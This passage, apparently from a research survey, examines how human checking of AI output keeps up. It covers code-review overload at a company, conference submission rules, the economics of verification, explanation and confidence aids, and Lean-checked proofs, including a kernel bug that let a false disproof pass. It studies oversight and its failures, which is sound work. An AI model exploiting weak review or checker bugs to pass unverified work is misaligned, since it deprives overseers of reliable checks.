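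The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise could have happened without AI, so He and colleagues used staggered difference-in-differences, which is called "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while those colleagues' output rises by 10%. Dividing 1.30 by 1.10 gives about 1.18, so the estimated effect of AI is a rise of about 18%.

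The comparison is fair only if the developers who started using AI would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output was flat in the months before they started, which supports this, but some may have changed how they worked in the same month for other reasons. The main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. About 12% came immediately, and the rest built up as people used the tools more. Two methods that compare AI users only with people who had not yet started give gains of 14% and 18%, both too uncertain to rule out no effect. He et al. think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

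The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers had more changes to read, and the changes were typically larger. Reviewers in Baum's study missed more errors in large changes, which suggests that the larger size makes the extra volume harder to review.

### Where the reviews went

The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

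The percentages don't show how much the number of pull requests grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, so the table applies the percentages to those totals.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on rose by about two thirds, roughly matching the growth in the number of reviewers, even though the share that received comments fell by almost half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for reviews that led to a comment, and nearly all the additional pull requests were approved silently or received no human review. A few people reviewed far more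 than the median.

These review figures have no comparison group, unlike the estimate of developers' output. They describe one company before and after, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically. Nobody can tell how much human review would have fallen if managers had made a different decision about the same volume.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after He and colleagues accounted for size. The AI-authored ones also drew about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of revision. The researchers see the delay as a sign of a bottleneck, but a general backlog would slow both kinds of pull request in the same month, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Reviewers may have found the AI-authored code harder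 to understand, or developers may have used AI for more complicated changes.

Company-wide waiting times are clearer evidence of a backlog. Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The equivalent time for all pull requests peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped this kind of review, so a manager who looked only at overall waiting times would have concluded that the problem was over.

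### Did the code get worse?

He and colleagues did not find that developers had to undo or repair a larger share of changes, which would be expected if reviewers had been letting many more serious faults through. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times with AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times.

Developers did not spend noticeably more of their effort on follow-up fixes either. In the week after an AI-authored pull request was merged, the developer who opened it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. The same developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests a general rise in activity.

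This is the best evidence that the company could cut human review without an immediate drop in quality, and it covers many changes. It may also mean that much of the earlier human review added little protection, because reviewers were approving harmless changes without comment rather than catching serious faults.

He and colleagues give several reasons why their measures could miss harm. Developers may have used AI for safer changes. A rapid rise in the total number of changes dilutes the share of reverts. The researchers could link a fix to an earlier change only by author, repository and date, so they didn't know whether both touched the same files. Their records also left out incidents in the running product and code that works now but will be difficult to change later. With fewer people reading the code, it may take longer for someone to notice a fault and revert it. Even if the share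 of faulty changes stayed constant, the company would have three times as many of them.

Other data suggest greater harm. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes figures from the analytics company Faros AI covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Bugs per developer would rise anyway if each person produced more, but incidents per pull request would not, and He and colleagues could not see this kind of harm. However, the figures come from a vendor, and incidents could have grown quickly and still be rare. The figures give reason to doubt that the one company's flat revert rate holds elsewhere, but they don't show that less human review caused the incidents.

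### Whose time does AI save?

Measurements of how much time AI saves usually cover the person doing the task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known such experiment, run at METR, which evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

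The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, yet afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now many generations old, so the slowdown applies to early 2025. The 39-point gap between the actual and perceived effects is probably more lasting, because it shows that experienced people can misjudge whether a tool saves them time.

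Later results suggest that the slowdown has ended. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the work that AI speeds up most, and METR considers its figures weak evidence that likely understates the speedup.

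Two newer sources report larger gains, but neither compares work with AI to work without it. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them three times faster but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts the size of these answers, partly because of its earlier finding about misjudged time. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent up to eight hours making a training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A clock can measure how fast a script runs, so the task needed much less human checking than most work.

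None of these figures includes the reviewer's time. In the 2025 experiment, the developers recorded the hours they spent responding to a colleague's review, but not the hours the colleague spent writing it. An author who saves an hour but gives a colleague an extra 40 minutes of reading has saved the organisation only 20 minutes. If the colleague is one of the few people who understand that part of the code, those 20 minutes may not be worth the colleague's 40. The amount of extra code can be large. In a note on AI and research productivity, Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

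Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began introducing AI. The company promoted the tools through "AI ambassadors" and a scale on which staff assessed their own use. Staff described problems including heavier mental and practical workloads, and anxiety about being accountable for work an AI system had produced. Checking became stressful when they had to rebuild enough understanding of the code to answer for it.

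Both light and heavy users of AI reported these burdens, and they were not resisting AI. Twenty-one interviews at one company can't show how common the problem is or whether it leads to more errors, but they suggest why holding reviewers accountable may have limited value when the employer gives them no more time. Alami and colleagues recommend that employers recognise verification as legitimate work. By contrast, the target at He's company counted the pull requests engineers merged but not the ones they reviewed.

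### When the reviewers can't control who submits

People who accept work from the public have fewer options than a company, which can hire more reviewers or tell its developers to slow down. In *Moratorium* (2026), the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that he would not look at any report of errors in one of his books submitted after 25 November 2026 until he had posted an updated list of that book's known errors. He had welcomed such reports for more than fifty years, but readers with language models were now sending them faster than he could read them. In a random sample of recent reports, the vast majority repeated what others had already sent.

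Each error report should be easy to check because it points to the problem. Leike hoped to use this asymmetry to supervise AI. But it doesn't help once the number of reports grows faster than the time needed to check each one shrinks. Knuth could ask assistants or an AI system to sort the reports, but he wants to take personal responsibility for getting everything right and insists on verifying everything carefully. Posting the updated lists should help, because readers can check whether an error has already been reported before they write.

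Scientific conferences face the same pressure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. That is about 17 for each of the 99 members of the committee that selects papers. In *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It also reported that submissions to SODA, which covers algorithms, rose by 50% in a year, and that submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR went from 20,000 to 60,000. ICLR had already grown from 12,000 the year before, so AI-written papers may not account for all of this growth.

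STOC responded with stricter submission rules. Each author could appear on at most five papers, under their own name, and the organisers would post every submission publicly, which the committee hoped would discourage unfinished drafts. The committee had thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules. The total exceeded that range even with the cap, though nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Capping papers per author does little if the growth comes from more authors.

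Every paper also needed a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining its main ideas. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions* (2026), authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk, and the committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Watching 1,665 videos of 25 minutes would take almost 700 hours, so reviewers don't have to watch them. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

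The video moves some of the effort back to the person who submits. Someone who can generate a paper in an afternoon still has to understand it well enough to present it. This should reduce the number of papers that nobody understands, but the quality of a talk does not show whether a proof is correct. The committee describes the rules as experiments and has not yet reported whether they saved reviewers any time.

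### Is human checking becoming the scarce resource?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turned this pattern into a theory of the whole economy. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and on experience that takes years to build. The gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They sort work into four zones by these two costs.

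| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A program that renames holiday photos belongs in the safe industrial zone. The recommendation to close a clinic belongs in the runaway risk zone, because an AI system can write it in minutes but nobody can confirm it before the board meets. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use such work unchecked because the companies, like the clinic manager, keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Measured output would then rise faster than its real value, a result the economists call a "hollow economy".

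Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by first doing routine versions of it, so if AI takes over junior jobs, fewer people will become experts who can check its output. They call this the "missing junior loop". It extends Bainbridge's argument about individual skill to a whole profession. Meanwhile, senior staff help train their replacements by turning what they know into data for AI systems.

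The evidence for the missing junior loop is indirect. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Murray cites a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. This does not yet show a shortage of experts, which would take years to appear. Shen and Tamkin's experiment adds some support, because the programmers who learned with AI fell furthest behind on finding errors. But Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to provide simulated practice that helps people learn faster, and it is unknown which effect is larger.

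The theory's weakest assumption is that verification must remain tied to human time. The effort a check takes also depends on the form of the work, and a computer can check an answer that comes with a certificate. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools could increase the capacity to verify, and they urge companies and governments to invest in them. But then the gap widens only if automation improves faster than these tools do, and we can't infer that from the biological limits of human reviewers. They also warn that AI systems that check each other may share blind spots. That is a reason to test such tools, but it doesn't establish that they fail.

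The company in He's study shows how difficult the theory is to test with ordinary business records. About a third of its pull requests went without human review, and reverts did not rise. If the automated reviewers were doing a good job, human attention limited the company's useful output much less than the theory predicts. If they were missing faults that nobody had found yet, the company had the hidden damage that Catalini and colleagues describe, even though reverts stayed flat.

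A company could distinguish these possibilities without reviewing everything by having experienced reviewers examine a random sample of the changes nobody had read, much as Knuth sampled his error reports. If 1% of those changes had a serious fault, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, provided the reviewers caught every fault. The sample would not need to be larger if the company produced ten times as much code, so estimating average quality need not take more work as output grows. The company would still not know which of the changes outside the sample were faulty.

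## Which aids make checking easier for a person?

People who can't get more time or expertise may still be able to make checking easier. An AI system could explain its answer, link each figure to a source or mark low-confidence parts. The checker could split the work into pieces, follow a checklist or write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. These aids are useful if they shorten the check or help the checker catch more errors. Some do neither and only make people more confident in the output, which is harmful whenever the output is wrong.

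### When does an explanation help?

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze or trust the system. If the system also highlights the path, that path is a certificate, like the two primes in the factoring problem, and the person can follow it to check whether it crosses a wall.

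Most explanations that researchers have tested describe how a system reached its answer but give the user no way to confirm it. For example, a system that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime might show a judge which facts influenced the prediction most.

Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies and checked whether a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. They did in all five comparisons where the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did better when people saw just the answer and a confidence score. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld already knew how each study had turned out when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

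Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) add in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that whether people study an explanation depends on how much easier checking is than doing the task. If both take about the same effort, people have little reason to study it. The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits and a simulated AI system that suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first experiment saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

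The highlighted path made people accept fewer wrong exits in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but it made no clear difference in small (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). The researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes too. In later experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when the explanation took less effort to follow, and when a correct answer earned them more money. This is how people would behave if they were saving effort.

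Mazes are an unusually easy case for checking, because every wrong explanation had a visible fault. An explanation of a wrong cost model may contain no step that looks impossible.

### Explanations and sources from language models

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and source links on questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions. Each question came with an answer the researchers had prepared using GPT-4o, and half of these answers were wrong.

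| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Own final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more of the AI system's answers, both right and wrong. Source links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the share of wrong answers they caught rose from 21.8% to 31.8%. People spent longer on wrong answers when they had links, about 83 seconds compared with 53 without. The links also made people more confident, even when the AI system was wrong.

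However, people opened the links in only 22% to 28% of cases, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the AI system was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who ignored the links. Careful people may open more links, which could explain part of the difference. Although the sources were mostly accurate and relevant, people who opened one still got most of these questions wrong.

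More people look at evidence when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents in the same window as an AI system's verdict on a claim, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how often people would have used wrong verdicts without them.

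A written explanation did not clearly change how often people used wrong verdicts, but it reduced the share who opened every document from 83% to between 55% and 57%. Explanations may therefore shorten checking without causing people to catch fewer errors, at least when the evidence is one click away.

People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with a single error planted in some of it. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or broke the problem into smaller questions, but those formats led to more false alarms, and participants were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. But plain steps can become too long. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning hard to follow because it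 was repetitive and poorly structured.

The clinic manager might instead want to see the calculation behind each figure. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that shows the steps behind a percentage when the user points at it. In the first experiment, 90 people rated ten correct statements about online shopping from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average rating was 0.93 without an explanation and 2.55 with the steps. It was nearly as high (2.44) for people who saw program code instead, although 17 of those 30 people were beginners at programming or had never done any. Some of them may have trusted the statements because code appeared next to them, whether or not they could follow it.

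Four of the ten statements in the second experiment were wrong, and people who saw the steps rated these as less accurate. But the display had already marked the wrong statements in red. People evidently believe a correct warning, but the experiment did not test whether the steps would help them find an unmarked error.

### Showing how sure the system is

A warning about the doubtful parts of an answer could show people where to look. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how detailed such a warning should be in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. People could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words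 with the highest model uncertainty.

When answers came with one score for the whole answer, people reported searching the internet in 51.2% of cases where the AI system was wrong and 39.7% where it was right. There was no clear difference with plain answers or shaded words. The score probably explains only part of the difference. Before statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.7 points with the score and 8.7 points with plain answers, so people seem to have been somewhat suspicious of wrong answers even without a score.

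The more selective searching did not lead to better answers.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers overruled | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 82.7% | 48.3% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 44.9% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 48.1% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 42.7% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance. But shaded words made people agree with the AI system more often overall, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. Compared with plain answers, scores for each step made people open links about 43% less often and search the web about 28% less often. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised the key information.

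Someone who reads the scores instead of the sources depends on the scores being right, but language models are often overconfident about wrong answers. GPT-4o mini is also a small, old model, and better estimates might help more. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises studies which found that marking doubtful words can make people rely less on wrong answers, though it often slows them down and doesn't reliably improve their judgement.

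### Splitting and ordering the work

Changing how a person goes through the work can help too. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) describes an experiment in which 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a game like Pac-Man. The changes gave one enemy a new behaviour and reorganised code that all the enemies used, and the researchers had planted three errors in them. Half the participants received all the changes in one pull request, while the other half received two, one for the new behaviour and one for the reorganisation.

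Splitting the changes led to fewer false alarms, which saves the author of the code some pointless work. A higher catch rate was not among the experiment's main findings, but with only three errors and 14 people in each group, it could easily have missed an improvement. Splitting changes by purpose rather than by file makes it more likely that related parts stay together. If the online shop had given each of its three files to a different reviewer, none of them could have seen the delocalised defect in the discount.

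Reviewers also have to choose where to start. Most review tools list files alphabetically. Rahman, Codabux and Roy surveyed 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), and only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best, while 63.9% worried that it might make them miss bugs. The paper also cites an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 developers were 64% less likely to find an error in the last file than in the first.

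File order therefore affects how many errors a reviewer catches, but a better order mostly redistributes attention rather than increasing it. Putting the riskiest file first should catch more errors there, but may let more through in the last one. This is worthwhile if the reviewer knows which file is riskiest. The clinic manager could read the cost model before the travel times, while still fresh.

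An inexperienced reviewer can use a checklist to see where errors usually occur. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, had 70 developers review one small and two large code changes. Most of the developers rarely reviewed code. Some worked without guidance, some had a checklist, and some used a tool that took them through a checklist step by step.

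People who used the step-by-step tool found more errors in the small change, and people with the ordinary checklist found more in one of the large changes. Neither aid helped consistently, and performance was low in all three groups. With this many comparisons, some of the favourable results may be due to chance.

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues had expected guidance to work by lowering cognitive load, but people with a higher load found more errors. They suggest that novices may need more mental effort to do well. If a checklist makes a review feel easier because the reviewer is thinking less, the reviewer could therefore miss more errors.

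### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are obstacles, such as a delay or a question, that make people think before they can accept an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested several of them with about 200 people, according to *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. When the AI made wrong suggestions, people did better with these obstacles than with explanations. But they disliked the obstacles, and those who already tended to enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

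Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the obstacles also made people accept fewer correct suggestions. Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a forced pause lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 35% and of right answers from 95% to 85%. People then catch three more errors but reject eight more right answers. Even before counting the time it takes, the pause is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless rejection. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which forcing functions and similar aids reduced reliance on wrong answers without making people's reliance more appropriate overall.

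It also matters which question reviewers are asked. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some were asked to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, some were asked a "what if" question about how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase cognitive load. Doing both was no better than looking for assumptions alone, but participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful. For the clinic analysis, a question about assumptions might lead the manager to notice that the savings depend on every nurse agreeing to move to another site.

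### Should the doctor or the AI system go first?

A more demanding way to make people think is to have them finish their own answer before they see the machine's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this with showing the AI's analysis first, using 70 doctors working on written cases. One group saw an analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 before giving their own. The other group answered with conventional resources first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. In both groups, the system also listed agreements and disagreements and commented on each diagnosis.

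Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% after revising their answers with the AI system, and 85% when they started with the AI system. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who started with the AI system scored 8.9 points higher. They also took about ten and a half minutes per case, a minute less than the other group, though this difference could also be due to chance.

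This result doesn't show whether thinking first is better or worse for checking, because the trial reported overall scores, not how often doctors caught the AI system's errors. The AI system alone averaged 87%, and copying a machine that usually does better than the person raises the person's score. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI system's analysis and fell in 12.

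Having doctors answer first also seems to have made the AI system's analysis less independent. Doctors entered their answers before the system produced its analysis. The system was instructed to work separately, but their answers may have influenced it. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the system did. A second opinion is less useful as a check if it depends on the first. Hospitals could avoid this by having the system finish its analysis without the doctor's answer and hiding that analysis until the doctor has answered.

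### Has any aid worked on output the user could not have produced?

Most participants in these experiments could have done the work themselves, given enough time. Developers can write code, doctors can diagnose patients, and most people can solve a maze. Source links helped people catch a larger share of errors on questions they couldn't answer from memory, but they could have looked up the answers.

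For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that participants would generally be unable to solve or verify. They showed high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. They were randomly assigned to five conditions, with 25 people in each. The catch rates below are calculated from the published shares of correct verdicts and accepted right answers.

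| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 47% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6% | 48% | 56.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75.0% | 42% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 45% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53% | 60.4% |

Guessing would give the correct verdict 50% of the time. People who saw the full reasoning did as well overall as people who saw arguments for and against, but only because they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments for and against were the only aid clearly associated with both accepting more right answers and catching more errors. These arguments helped most when participants did not think they could solve the problem.

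This is the most promising result for people like the clinic manager, but it is weak evidence. Participants still missed almost half of the wrong answers. Each group gave about 200 verdicts, and even if these were independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 53.8% and 60.4% nearly one time in five. An experiment would need at least 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size. Asking an AI system for the best case against its own recommendation takes only a minute, so the manager loses little by trying it, but nobody has tested whether it would help someone find a fault in a forty-page analysis.

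## Can the checking be handed to machines?

None of these aids reliably helped people catch errors in work they could not have done themselves. Another option is to give part of the checking to a machine, so the person has less to judge. With a computer-checked proof, the person mainly has to judge whether it proves the right thing. With software tests, the person also has to consider any cases the tests leave out. An AI reviewer can be wrong, and a person who watches two AI systems debate still has to decide which one to believe.

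### How a computer checks a proof

In a formal proof, every step is small enough for a computer to check against fixed rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians, and Hales (2026) introduces it in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks the proof, accepting a step only if it follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result by one of the permitted rules.

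Suppose a proof goes from *a*² = *b*² to *a* = *b*. The kernel rightly rejects this step, since *a* could be 3 and *b* could be −3. If the proof first shows that neither number is negative and cites a theorem for that case, the kernel accepts the step. A single rejected step makes the whole proof fail.

A person can therefore skip the proof and read only the theorem and the definitions it uses. For a set of results that OpenAI released in August 2026, this meant reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article by the company noze.

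Until recently, writing formal proofs took too long for most purposes. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November, Anthropic could do the same in 30 hours.

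### True but not understood

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October 2026 with a Lean version, shows what people gain from such a check. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) roughly describes the conjecture as the idea that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even for someone who would accept a poor approximation.

The conjecture is about puzzles in which each variable takes one of *k* values and each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies all the constraints, it is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and letting the constraints determine the rest. The difficulty begins when a few constraints have to fail. According to the conjecture, for every small ε there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every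 problem in NP) to distinguish puzzles in which some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles in which no assignment satisfies more than ε of them.

Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the hundreds of proofs OpenAI had published the day before. One was of a conjecture that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, because its citations were confusing and it didn't explain how it got around known impossibility results. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

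Moshkovitz could therefore learn that the conjecture was true well before she could learn why. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, says he believes results that Lean has verified but considers that belief basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

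Few people could meet that standard for everything they rely on. Lean's certificate is enough for someone who only needs to know that a better approximation is out of reach, but it doesn't much help someone who needs to understand the proof to adapt it to a different problem.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The person still has to make sure the formal theorem is the intended one. If the Lean version of the Unique Games Conjecture covered only some ε instead of every ε, it would be much weaker, but Lean would still accept a valid proof of it.

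The online shop that charged $44 instead of $45 shows how this can go wrong in ordinary software. Suppose the shop asks an AI system to prove that its checkout is correct, and the system proves that every basket's total is a whole number. The owner may well approve this theorem, assuming that the total is in cents and knowing that nobody can pay a fraction of a cent. Lean accepts the proof because the code rounds each price to a whole number, and whole numbers add up to a whole number. But the code rounds to whole dollars, so the customer still pays the wrong amount even though the theorem is true.

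A better theorem would be that the charge in cents is always 90% of the sum of the listed prices in cents, rounded once at the end. Nobody could prove this about the faulty code, because it charges 4,400 cents for four items at 1,250 cents each, and the correct charge is 4,500. The owner would have to compare one sentence with what the shop wants to charge, which is much easier than comparing three files. But the owner still has to notice that the first theorem doesn't mention a unit.

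Some misstatements come to light because they make the theorem false. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Stating it in Lean for all natural numbers is a mistake, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but any attempt to prove it will fail. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove, like the shop's, is not exposed in this way.

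Readers also have to check that the Lean code covers the result they care about. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised formal versions of many but not all of the October proofs. Buzzard counts about 290 results with Lean code, and in around 38, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture.

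OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal versions "could have issues" (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Three papers that had no Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

Reading only the statement can also be a lot of work. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. The theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably make such a precise theorem false, but the proof's existence is weaker evidence than a careful reading of the definitions would be.

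### What else the person has to trust

A Lean check covers only the Lean proof, which need not match the argument in the accompanying paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and finds that they do not correspond. An AI system asked to translate a flawed written proof into Lean can repair it or replace it with another argument. The theorem is still true, but readers of the paper may be learning from an unverified argument.

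Bastounis and colleagues also show that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't measure how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary papers.

The kernel can also have faults. In July 2026, Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous mathematical problem. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in the kernel. It also passed an old version of nanoda, a separate checker by a different programmer. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

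The case for separate checkers is stronger than this episode suggests. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's. According to his *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean now also comes with con-leche, a kernel that Anthropic's Claude wrote and proved consistent under human supervision. The checking method cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself is inconsistent, but a bug in the compiler that turns the method into a working program could still cause errors. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people used the kernel in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

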